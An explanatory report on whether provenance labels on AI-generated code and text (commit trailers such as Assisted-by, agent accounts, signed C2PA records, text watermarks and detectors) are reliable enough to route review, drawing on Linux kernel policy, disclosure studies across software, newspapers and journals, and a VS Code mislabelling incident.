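# Are provenance labels on AI-generated code and text reliable enough to route oversight?

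## What is a provenance label, and what does routing oversight by it involve?

A provenance label is any mark or record stating that an AI system made a piece of work or helped a person make it. On an article, it may be a note under the headline. In software, it is usually a line in the project's change history. These labels are useful for copyright, giving credit and research on how people work with AI. Some organisations also use them to route oversight, which means deciding what kind of review each piece of work gets and how much.

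Routing is necessary because AI systems produce code and text much faster than people can read either with care, so someone has to choose what gets a close reading. Open-source software projects, which accept changes from strangers, met this problem early. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, write that the volume of wholly or partly AI-generated contributions has outpaced many projects' capacity to maintain their software. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is one of the largest such projects. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* describes the time of reviewers and maintainers (the people who decide what enters each part of the kernel) as "a scarce resource", and argues that knowing which portions of a contribution came from tools helps to conserve it. One reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code gave up the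 duty over the volume of poor AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

### A commit and its label

Programmers record their work in commits. A commit is one recorded change in a project's history, stored with its author's name, a date and a message. On hosting sites such as GitHub, contributors bundle commits into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before merging it. Kernel contributors mostly send their changes as emailed patches instead, often with a cover letter that introduces a series of them, but the review step is much the same. Here is an invented commit message in the format that the kernel prescribed in the summer of 2026:

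```
usb: free transfer buffer when probe fails

The probe function allocates a buffer and returns early if the
device does not respond. Free the buffer on that path as well.

Assisted-by: LLM smatch
Signed-off-by: Hanne Lund <hanne@example.org>
```

The last two lines are trailers, structured lines at the end of a commit message that software can find and count. The first is the provenance label. It records that a large language model (LLM) and smatch, a program that searches code for common errors, both helped with the patch. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page said at the time that contributions made with AI tools "should include" this line. Contributors could also list specialised analysis tools, but were to leave out everyday tools such as editors and compilers.

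The second trailer is a sign-off. By adding it, Lund certifies the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short legal statement that she wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open source. Android's *Sign your work* reproduces the kernel's wording. The Linux kernel documentation says that only humans can legally certify the statement, so it forbids AI agents to add this line. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure that it meets the licensing requirements, add a personal sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. A sign-off therefore identifies who is accountable for the patch, but it cannot stand in for a provenance label because it looks the same whether that person wrote all of the code or none of it.

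Linux kernel developers debated AI policy at their 2025 Maintainers Summit, and guidance followed in early 2026. The version for kernel 7.0 called for an Assisted-by tag with the name of the AI tool and the version of its model. On the project's mailing list, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for including these details, though he did not vouch for either. Developers could find the commits that a model might have tainted if a court ruled against it, or check its commits if it turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. In July, the maintainer Christian Brauner (2026) replaced the model's name with "LLM" in a patch titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He argued that the name gave free advertising to proprietary software companies and added little or no useful information.

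Some developers wanted to drop the tag that month. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, objected that it was already useful for many patches in his areas. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that by October he supported removal. Attendees at the Maintainers Summit on 8 October 2026 agreed to end the requirement, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), and the kernel's page on AI assistants no longer has a section on attribution. The ban on AI sign-offs remains. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, and attendees at the summit suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter.

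### Where labels come from

A reader who finds "Assisted-by: LLM" in a commit cannot tell from the line who put it there. Lund may have typed it, her coding tool may have appended it automatically, or a language model may have written it while composing the commit message. Who controls the label and what a missing label means both depend on which of these happened.

When the label is the contributor's own statement, the contributor has full control over it. A statement may be missing because no AI was involved, or because the contributor hadn't read the rule, thought the help too small to mention, or preferred not to disclose it. David Hildenbrand (2026), a kernel maintainer, wrote that when he saw no tag, he was "clueless" about whether and how an LLM had been used.

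Other labels come from ordinary program code inside the tool. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and submits code changes with little human input. The software around it may add a fixed trailer to each commit, such as Co-authored-by with the product's name. Some agents also submit work under their own account, so the author field acts as the label. The vendor chooses the default, but the user may be able to change the setting or edit the message afterwards. If the trailer is missing, a reviewer can infer at most that this tool left no label on the commit. Code that someone copied from a chatbot would never have had one.

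An agent's own account is less mechanical, since the language model describes its part in the work, usually because somebody instructed it to. The kernel relied partly on this method. The summer version of its documentation instructed AI assistants that fixed a bug to commit the fix with a detailed message, omit the sign-off and add the Assisted-by line. The company that trained the model and the user who instructs it each have some control over the account, but it also depends on what text the model happens to produce. A missing account may mean only that the model never received the instruction or did not follow it. The method does allow more detail. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) found it easy to teach an agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which names the tasks the AI performed. But the description is generated text, so it can be wrong.

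A watermark is a statistical pattern that a system puts into its output during generation so that a matching test can find it later. In a common design for text, a secret key determines which words the system slightly favours at each step, and the test checks whether those words turn up more often than they would by chance. The company that runs the model decides whether to use a watermark and who may test for it. A negative test may mean that a person or a different model wrote the text, that the passage is too short to show the pattern, or that later rewriting removed it.

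A signed record is a statement about the work, signed cryptographically by whoever holds the signing key. Others can check that the statement came from that key and that nobody has altered the signed material since. These checks do not show whether the statement is true. If there is no record, either nobody issued one or it became separated from the work.

The last source is a detector, a program that estimates from the content alone whether an AI made it. The reviewing organisation can run a detector without the author's cooperation and chooses the threshold score above which an item counts as AI-made. A detector can give a result for every item it can process, so a missing mark means only that the score fell below the threshold, which is a narrower meaning than a missing declaration has. Lowering the threshold catches more AI work but also marks more human work by mistake.

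### Four measures of a label

Suppose that a project receives 100 pull requests in a month, and that somebody knows the true origin of each.

| | Labelled as AI-made | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Human-made | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all work that is AI-made, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Coverage, usually called recall or true positive rate in studies of detectors, is the share of AI-made work that is labeled, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of human work wrongly labeled as AI-made, here 3 out of 60, or 5%. Precision is the share of labeled work that is AI-made, here 10 out of 13, or about 77%.

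Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, and the base rate links them. If b is the base rate, c the coverage and f the false positive rate, then precision equals bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). If coverage stays at 25% and the false positive rate at 5%, but only 4 of the 100 pull requests are AI-made, the labels fall on one AI-made item and about five human ones. Precision drops to roughly 17%, although the labelling method is no worse than before. With 80 AI-made pull requests, the labels fall on 20 AI-made items and one human item, for a precision of 95%. But 60 of the 79 unlabelled items are AI-made too, so a project learns very little from a missing label even when the labels are nearly always right.

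All of these figures, and every cell of the table, depend on where one draws the line between AI-made and human-made work. A person may write a function and let a model tidy it, or describe a function and let a model write it. The Linux kernel documentation's guidelines on generated content, for instance, apply when a tool created "a meaningful amount" of the contribution. Two people could apply that test to the same patch and disagree.

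### Routing by label

An organisation that routes oversight by label sets a rule for how labelled work is handled and, at least by implication, how the rest is handled. Labelled work might go to a second reviewer, go through more tests, or need a senior colleague's approval, as under Amazon's sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes. Many software projects ask contributors to disclose AI use with some such use of the label in mind. Hora and Robbes examined 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. They classed 60 of the policies as requiring disclosure, though at least one of these, from the application framework Electron, only encourages it. The reason given in the policy of ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, is that disclosure helps maintainers "perform appropriate reviews".

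Routing can also mean giving some contributions less attention. Linux Stans reported that at the October summit one kernel developer half-jokingly proposed a Not-assisted-by tag, and another, Arnd Bergmann, replied that it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. A maintainer who works that way reserves time for human newcomers, who may learn from the help.

Whichever direction the rule takes, it depends on six separate conditions.

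1. AI work has to carry labels. At a coverage of 25%, three quarters of the AI-made work escapes the rule.

2. The labels have to be true. A false label on human work wastes a reviewer's time and may cost the contributor a fair hearing.

3. Labels have to contain enough about the AI's part. Hildenbrand complained that even when he saw the kernel's tag, he still did not know how the contributor had used the LLM. What counts as enough depends on the purpose. A list of tasks such as Ryabitsev's helps somebody who is reviewing a patch today, whereas a search for the past output of one faulty model needs the model's name, which the kernel removed in July.

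4. Labels have to survive copying, editing and merging. The summit's agreement, in a passage that LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes from the news site LWN, was that information about how a patch came about need not go into the changelog, the permanent description of the change. A cover letter can inform the first reviewer and still be out of sight for somebody who reads the code's history years later. Signed records have a harder time, since a small change to the signed material breaks the signature. A contributor who signs as Blake (2026) withdrew a proposal for a signed kernel trailer after conceding that emailing patches and applying them to newer code would invalidate most of the signatures.

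5. Reviewers have to use the labels well. A label improves oversight only if the person or AI system that reads it then finds more of the real problems. A reviewer could just as easily reject sound work on sight, or relax over anything unlabelled.

6. AI authorship has to carry information about risk. Reviewers are looking for defects, security holes and false statements, and the label is only a stand-in for those. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, disputes that it is a good one. In his view, Linuxiac reported, what matters is whether developers understand their code, and the use of AI does not settle that.

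A weakness in one condition can cancel a strength in another, as the example of the 100 pull requests shows. Suppose 10% of AI-made items and 5% of human-made items contain a serious defect. The project would then have seven defective items on average. The 13 labelled items would contain 1.15 of them on average, or 16% of the total, while 13 items drawn at random would contain 13%. Perfect labels would mark all 40 AI-made items, which would contain four of the seven expected defective items, or 57%, compared with 40% for a random draw of the same size. If AI-made and human-made work were equally risky, even perfect labels would do no better than a random draw. These estimates also depend on labelled AI work being as risky as unlabelled AI work, which may not be true if the contributors who disclose their use of AI are also the ones who check its output.

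## How much AI-generated work carries a label?

Labels in a fixed format are easy to count, but the share of AI-generated work that carries one is harder to calculate because the total amount of such work is usually unknown. Most published figures therefore give labels as a share of something else, such as all commits, commits that mention an AI tool, or articles that a detector has flagged. These figures range from 0.1% to 64%, and much of that spread comes from the different denominators.

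### Labels in widely used software

In the summer of 2026, a scan of 5,682 GitHub repositories counted the labels on a year of commits. These repositories hold the code for the software packages that other programs depend on most, across 16 public registries. Four kinds of signal counted as a label:

- a known AI agent as the commit's author or committer
- a known AI identity in a Co-authored-by trailer
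- an Assisted-by trailer that names an AI tool or model
- an attribution format specific to one tool

The scan excluded messages that only mentioned a tool. It also checked the contents of each Assisted-by trailer, because developers also use that trailer to credit people.

In the year to 29 July 2026, 2.93% of commits (17,279 of 589,798) carried at least one signal. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Over the same period, the share of active repositories with at least one labelled commit in the month rose from 2.4% to 15.4%.

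Almost all of this growth came from trailers and similar notes that declare AI assistance. Commits under an agent's own account only went from 0.40% to 0.41% of the total. The sharpest rise, in February and March, came mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which adds a co-author trailer unless the user turns it off. Its trailers appeared on 97 commits in December, 325 in January, 753 in February and 2,037 in March. Over the same months, the equivalent trailers from Cursor, a rival tool, went from 1 to 48, and those from GitHub Copilot went from 1 to 2. If contributors in general had become more open about using AI, the other tools' trailers should have grown on a similar scale. Anthropic also released two new models in February, so people may have used Claude Code more. Either way, one vendor's default setting accounts for much of the increase in labelling.

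The labels are also unevenly spread. Only 687 of the 3,533 repositories active during the year had any, and ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of the total. Packages in NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, had an unusually high rate of 6.84%, but six account owners connected with Microsoft supplied nearly all of those labels. Without them, the rate falls to 0.88%. An average across projects is therefore a poor guide to any one project, and the choice of projects can change the measured rate severalfold. In the first half of 2026, the four signals appeared on 4.13% of commits in the full set of repositories, but on only 1.05% in fifteen large projects chosen by the analyst firm RedMonk.

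All of these percentages are minimums for AI use, because they omit code pasted from a chatbot, work by agents whose trailers the user had switched off, and disclosures made in a pull request but not in the commit. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, point out that configuration files can disable every trace that agents leave in commits. They searched for those files, files of instructions to agents, and labelled commits. They estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. That figure counts projects with any sign of an agent, so it cannot be converted into a share of commits, but it shows how much a search of commits alone can miss. In the scan of package repositories, 353 contained instructions for coding agents, and 125 of those had no labelled commit all year.

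AI's true share of commits could be far higher than the labeled share. If every label is correct, July's 5.32% would mean that AI made about 11% of commits if half of AI-made commits are labeled, or about 53% if only a tenth are. The commit records don't show which is closer.

### A project that AI wrote entirely

The share of AI-generated work that carries a label can be calculated exactly for one large project, because its developers know who wrote the code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents translated a long mathematical proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The proof supports MIP\*=RE, a major result in quantum complexity theory. Language models wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean and made every commit. People set the goals, settled disagreements between the code and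 the published proof, and audited the final theorem. Since all the commits are AI-generated, every commit without a label is unlabelled AI work.

The team searched the project's 2,778 commits for signs of their origin. Accounts named after agents made 464 of them. Another 324 were under a human developer's name but had a trailer naming an agent as co-author. In total, 788 commits (28.4%) were labelled. The remaining 1,990 looked like ordinary human work.

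Git, the program that records the commits, takes the author's name from the settings of the computer it runs on. Early in the project, agents worked in terminals on the developers' own machines, so Git recorded their commits under the developers' names, and the agents added no trailers. The team later gave the agents separate identities and configured the trailers. In the review discussions, agents also used the developers' credentials to post 782 replies to line-by-line comments, so GitHub attributed those replies to ordinary user accounts.

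The paper is about the use of AI, so nobody here was trying to hide it. Coverage was low because of how the tools were set up, and it would have been higher if the team had configured them sooner and lower if they had done so later. The 28.4% therefore can't serve as a correction factor for other projects. It does show that a developer's name on an unlabeled commit can be very weak evidence of human authorship, since a reviewer who took it as proof would have been wrong about all 1,990 of these commits.

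### Commits that mention AI

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) searched GitHub for terms such as "copilot", "chatgpt" and "ai generated", and used text patterns to sort the messages of 14,300 commits made between 2023 and 2025. Explicit disclosure, meaning a message that credited an AI with the work, such as "generated by Copilot", appeared in 29.5% of them. That is a share of the commits found by the search, not of all AI-assisted commits. Another 1.0% acknowledged some help, and 64.8% only mentioned a tool, as in "Adding Copilot support".

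The search misses most unlabelled AI work, because it is unlikely to find a commit whose message never mentions AI. It also picks up human work, since a person can add Copilot support to a program without using Copilot to write it. The 29.5% is therefore neither the share of AI-made commits that carry a label nor the share of all commits that do. GitHub returned at most 1,000 results for each search term, so the results for the most common terms were incomplete. The paper also describes its sample inconsistently, giving a minimum of 100 stars (a rough measure of a project's popularity) when 92.8% of the commits come from repositories with fewer.

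Kraishan's comparison between tools is more useful. Explicit disclosure appeared in 80.5% of commits associated with Claude and 9.0% of those associated with Copilot. Some of that gap may come from commits about Copilot as a product, but the gap fits the pattern in the package repositories, where labelling depended heavily on which tool a developer used. An earlier search found far fewer disclosures. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports 1,292 explicit admissions of AI use in the commit messages, code comments and documentation of 156 repositories, out of more than 250,000 sampled.

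Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, examined everything submitted to a fixed group of projects from January to September 2026. They compared 11 quantum computing software projects with 8 other scientific projects in Python.

| | Quantum projects | Other scientific projects |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that disclose AI use (median project) | 0.57% | 1.54% |
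| Pull requests that disclose AI use (median project) | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Projects whose pull request template asks about AI | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

They counted only attribution lines, such as trailers, in commits. In pull requests, they searched the whole text after deleting the template wording, so that a template's question about AI would not count as an answer.

The same team surveyed people who work with open-source quantum software, and 715 of the 917 who answered the question (78%) said they used AI tools for quantum tasks. Those tasks include reading papers and learning concepts, and the respondents are not necessarily the people who submitted code to the 11 projects, so the survey doesn't measure exactly how much AI code goes undisclosed. But since AI use is so common and well under 1% of the typical project's pull requests mention it, a good deal of AI-assisted code has probably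 entered these projects without a label.

One person's habits can also determine a project's disclosure rate. In one of the projects, half of the commits made in 2026 disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of its 1,145 disclosing commits. A high rate in such a project is almost useless for predicting whether a newcomer will disclose AI use in a patch.

### What projects ask contributors to disclose

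Many projects have no rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for AI policies and found them in 245. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. Of these, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 131 (46.6%) give no guidance on disclosure, and 13 (4.6%) explicitly do not require it. Hora and Robbes found a similar share requiring disclosure in their smaller set. Of all the projects examined, including those without a policy, roughly 7% require disclosure. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the search relied on file names and keywords and could have missed some policies.

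The policies also differ on where the label should go. They name the pull request description 68 times and the commit message 28 times, so a scan of commits will miss many contributors who disclosed AI use as the project asked. FreeCAD, a program for technical design, asks for disclosure in both places. RustPython asks for an Assisted-by trailer with the names of the agent and model, and tells contributors not to use Co-authored-by, the trailer that many agents add. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line", so a commit to that project may contain AI-generated code even if it has no AI trailer.

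Projects also set different thresholds for disclosure. The developers of Keras, a machine-learning library, ask about AI used "in any capacity", whereas those of the budgeting program Actual ask only when AI generated "a significant portion" of the work. The Godot game engine project presumes that changes of fewer than 15 lines are trivial. Projects most often ask contributors to describe how they used AI or to name the agent. Only 16 of the 122 content requirements that Hora and colleagues recorded concern the extent of AI's part, which is arguably what a reviewer most needs to know. A few projects have begun to ask contributors to choose between levels of AI involvement. Contributors to Kornia, a computer-vision library, can choose "human-written", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated", and the project promises not to punish anyone for choosing wrongly between the last two, since the distinction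 is blurry.

### Whether asking increases disclosure

The difference in disclosure between the scientific Python and quantum groups is consistent with an effect of asking contributors about AI, but it cannot establish one. Every project in the scientific Python group has a template that asks about AI, and that group's median rate of disclosure in pull requests is more than ten times the quantum group's. But the scientific Python projects may also receive more AI-assisted work, and may have changed their templates for that reason. Li and colleagues also found more variation within the two groups than between them.

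To show that a policy caused more disclosure, a study would need the date of each policy, the rate of labelling before and after it, and a comparison with similar projects that adopted no policy in the meantime. Of the 92 stand-alone AI policy files whose history Hora and colleagues traced, 84 date from 2026, the year Claude Code's automatic trailers became common. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore attribute labels to the policies that the tool was adding anyway. A comparison group solves this problem only if its contributors use the same mix of tools and adopt them at the same rate. Even then, a sudden influx of AI-written pull requests could both lead maintainers to write a policy and raise the number of labels.

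### Newspapers

Articles have no equivalent of a commit trailer that a program can count, so researchers have to find AI-written articles before they can check for a disclosure. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram marked 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in total. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

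The team then took 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and checked them by hand for any disclosure of AI use. Seven (3.5%) had one. Fewer than 15 of the 200 newspapers had a public policy on AI, so readers could seldom learn about AI use from the publisher either.

The 9.1% figure depends entirely on Pangram, and the research team includes staff of the company that makes it. The seven disclosures were counted by hand, but only in articles that Pangram had flagged. Any human-written articles it flagged by mistake had no AI use to disclose, and the sample can't show how often the AI-generated articles it missed carry a label. Detector errors would have to be very common to change the general picture, though. Even if half of the 200 articles were false alarms and all seven disclosures were in the other half, only 7% of the AI-generated articles in the sample would have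 a disclosure.

The 3.5% figure has two limitations. The sample includes one article per newspaper, so a small weekly counts as much as a chain paper that publishes AI-written copy every day. This matters because some owners disclose AI use for particular kinds of content, as Advance Publications does for weather reports. A "mixed" result also doesn't show what the AI did, and some newsrooms may consider light editing too minor to mention.

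### Research papers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that in January 2025, 3,556 of 5,114 leading academic journals (about 70%) required authors to disclose AI use. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found a disclosure in 76, or about 0.1%. The share of papers with a disclosure rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

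He and Bu estimated AI's share of the text across a large group of papers, using a statistical method that does not classify individual papers. In the first quarter of 2025 that estimate was about 40 times the rate of disclosure, which they express as one disclosing paper for every 40 with signs of AI use. The disclosures were counted directly, but the estimate of AI use depends on a form of AI detection, and formulaic technical prose or the style of non-native English speakers can inflate it. The method also cannot distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one that a model polished. The count of disclosures may have missed some, because the search covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections and some journals want the statement just before the references. The real gap may therefore be narrower than 40 to 1, although only very large errors would close it.

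The data give little sign that the policies made a difference. AI writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy, but most of these policies permit AI use, so this result doesn't show whether they increased disclosure. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, close to the roughly 70% expected by chance if papers were spread evenly across the journals. He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy, and some papers in the sample may have been reviewed before their journal had one. Their data therefore cannot show whether the policies increased disclosure.

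Disclosure rates are much higher at computer science conferences than in the journals. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements about AI use in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let them disclose in the paper or on a submission checklist. Prompting authors directly at submission may explain part of the gap. But the conference papers are also more recent and come from a field especially familiar with AI tools, so we can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

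Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the statements behind both conference figures, and its results matched those of human readers perfectly on a test set of 100 papers. Neither figure depends on a detector of AI writing, so neither measures coverage. The 36% of ICLR submissions without a statement are an unknown mix of papers whose authors used no AI and papers whose authors used it but did not disclose it.

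Most of the statements concern minor help. At ICLR, 96.5% of them mentioned editing text, 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code, and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who put synthetic data at the top of the list of uses that authors should disclose and editing near the bottom. Authors may use AI mostly for editing, or they may be more willing to disclose that use. Either way, the statements do little to show which papers rely on AI-generated data or analysis.

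Some statements may not describe the paper they appear in. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. It says that a language model helped with phrasing and grammar but played no part in the ideas or experiments, and that the authors take full responsibility. That may be true of many of the 95 papers, but authors can satisfy the conference's request by copying the statement without recording what they did, and their papers still count towards the 64%.

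## How reliable are labels that software writes automatically?

Nothing ties a disclosure statement in a paper to the work itself, so an author can paste in a stock one. A program that labels work while an AI system is generating it does not rely on anyone's memory or honesty. But programs vary in what they can observe and in how well their records survive.

### From editable trailers to signed records

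The weakest automatic record is a trailer, a line of plain text in a commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Copilot". On its own, it shows only that someone or something added those words. The author of the commit can delete it in seconds, and routine work can remove it by accident. Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one with a new message. If the maintainer writes that message from scratch, every trailer disappears. If the maintainer keeps all the trailers, a single AI co-author line applies to the whole combined commit, including the parts that a person wrote by hand. Because a trailer is attached to the commit rather than the code, a developer who copies a function into another project does not copy the label.

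A commit from the agent's own account is better evidence. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, Copilot's cloud-based coding agent is the author of every commit it makes, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. The hosting site checks a login before it accepts a change, so an outsider would find it hard to submit work from the agent's account. That check does not protect the author field inside a commit, which Git fills in from the user's settings. A careful reviewer would check which account submitted the pull request, though the account does not show what the person asked for or how closely anyone checked the result. A maintainer who squashes the agent's commits can also remove its name from the author field, and the name never appears there if the agent runs under a person's login, as happened with many of the commits in the MIP\*=RE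 project.

In March 2026 GitHub added a link to the record. The agent's commits now have a trailer called Agent-Logs-Url, which leads to the log of the session in which the agent made the change. An invented example looks like this:

```
Author: Copilot

Retry failed uploads up to three times

Co-authored-by: Hanne Lund <hanne@example.org>
Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
```

GitHub describes the link as permanent and suggests using it to understand a change during code review or to trace it later in an audit. Unlike a bare label, the log can show what Lund asked for and whether the agent ran the tests. It can't show that the agent's stated reasons were the real ones, because those are generated text too, and it doesn't cover anything Lund changed after the session ended. Squashing can remove the link as easily as any other trailer. The log is on GitHub's servers, so readers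 without permission can't open it.

A cryptographic signature is the hardest of these records to forge. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude attaches a signed note to the metadata of supported files it produces, such as PNG or JPG images. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that makers of cameras and photo-editing software also use. Anyone with a C2PA tool can verify the note, but it does not show how much of the picture Claude made, because Claude adds the same note to files it only processed.

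Signed records are also the easiest to break. OpenAI warns that such metadata can be lost when a file is uploaded, downloaded, resized, converted to another format or captured in a screenshot. Plain text has nowhere to hold it. Developers can sign commits, but a Git signature covers the exact files, the message and the link to the preceding commit, so squashing creates a new commit that the old signature doesn't fit. A similar problem led Blake to withdraw the signed kernel trailer. A valid signature can also mislead reviewers. If an agent runs on Lund's laptop while her signing key is unlocked, its commits can carry her signature even though she didn't write the code.

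### When VS Code credited Copilot by mistake

Automatic labels can be false as well as missing. It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author* describes a clear case involving VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In March 2026, version 1.110 introduced a setting, off by default, that adds a Copilot co-author trailer to commits involving AI-generated code. In April a Microsoft product manager proposed changing the default to "all", the broadest option, which adds the trailer after any interaction with AI, including accepting a suggested line. Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team approved the change and merged it on 16 April, without a release note or any other notice to users.

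Developers then found Copilot listed as co-author of commits that they had written without it. The co-author line appeared even for people who had switched off VS Code's AI features. The editor added it after the user had finished the commit message, so users couldn't see or delete it in the message box before committing. One developer quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* feared that the line would make people look as if they used an AI tool that their company had not approved.

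Vasyura apologised on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He wrote that the team had wanted to support a feature some customers expect, and that many similar tools do the same. In May Microsoft set the default back to off and corrected the fault that had credited Copilot when it was not in use. The fix was due in version 1.119.

The fix could not remove false trailers already in projects' histories. Editing an old commit's message changes the identity of that commit and every later one, which disrupts everyone who has a copy of the project, so few maintainers would do it to correct one line. The false trailers also look exactly like true ones, so any that reached the widely used packages described in the previous section would have raised the count of labelled commits there.

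In the worst case, a fault like this would make a label useless. Suppose that 20 of 100 commits are AI-made, and that half of the AI-made commits and half of the human ones come from an editor that labels every commit as AI-made. The editor labels 10 AI-made commits and 40 human ones. Coverage is 50%, but precision is only 20%, the same as the base rate, so a labelled commit is no more likely to be AI-made than an unlabelled one.

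### One label for a line or a whole feature

Even without the fault, the "all" setting would have put the same trailer on a commit in which a programmer accepted one suggested line and a commit in which an agent wrote a whole feature, and the label would have been accurate on both. A project that sent every labelled commit to a second reviewer would have that person check both, and as suggested lines became routine, most commits might need a second review. A narrower setting avoids this but leaves the smaller contributions unrecorded. The trailer can record only a yes or no for the whole commit, so a project has to choose between these two problems.

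Later edits make it even harder to tell who wrote a line. The `git blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Suppose an agent writes a function of 100 lines in a labelled commit, and a month later Lund renames a variable that appears in 60 of them. `git blame` now attributes those 60 lines to Lund's unlabelled commit, although the agent wrote the logic. Conversely, an agent that only changes the indentation of a file becomes, by default, the last author of every line it touched. The original commits are still in the history, and somebody investigating a security flaw could trace a line back through them, but a reviewer with an hour for a patch probably would not.

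A label is therefore most informative when someone reviews the new commit, and becomes less informative with each later edit to the code. The session log helps during that review because it can show what the agent did within the commit, but it helps little after later edits unless people keep following old links.

### How a text watermark works

Trailers, accounts and signatures are separate from the work they label, so they are lost when someone copies only the words. A watermark is copied with the words because it is in the choice of words. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) describes two designs, the green-list method, which is easier to follow, and SynthID-Text.

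A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. With a green-list watermark, the program uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into two apparently random halves, one of which is the green list for that step. It then raises the probabilities of the green tokens slightly before picking.

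Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", an example from Anthropic, and the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 45% and everything else 5%. If "overcast" is the only likely word on the green list and the bonus doubles its weight, its probability rises to about 62% and that of "grey" falls to about 34%. If the preceding word were different, the lists would change and "grey" might get the bonus. An absurd choice such as "sugary" stays very unlikely even when it is green, because its probability is still tiny after doubling.

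Someone with the key can rebuild the list for every step and count how many tokens in a passage are green. In text without the watermark, about half should be, just by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that expectation:

z = (G − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and p is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count.

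In a 200-token passage with p at one half, chance would make about 100 tokens green, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If 128 are green, z is 28 divided by 7.07, or 3.96, which unmarked text would reach only about once in 27,000 passages. In a 50-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens, 32 are green and 25 are expected. The standard deviation is 3.54, so z falls to 1.98, which unmarked text would reach about once in 40 passages. A test with a 1% false positive rate needs a z of about 2.33, so it would detect the watermark in the long passage but miss it in the short one.

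Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes that Google has used SynthID on Gemini's text since that year. The method Anthropic describes does not give listed words a bonus, as the green list does. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "grey" and "overcast", and the watermark replaces that number with one calculated from the key and the few preceding words. Across many sentences, "grey" appears as often as it would without the watermark, but a tester with the key can check whether the choices match the calculated numbers more often than expected by chance. As with the green list, the evidence gets stronger as the number of free choices grows.

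### Why source code holds a weaker signal

At some steps, the model has no real choice about what to write next. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has one sensible continuation, and says that the watermark doesn't affect such steps. Code has many such steps. A programmer who has declared a variable called `buffer` must use that name to refer to it, and the language's syntax determines most of the punctuation. Comments and the names of new variables leave more freedom. Code therefore generally holds less of the watermark than other text, and Anthropic expects the watermark's effect on the working code to be negligible.

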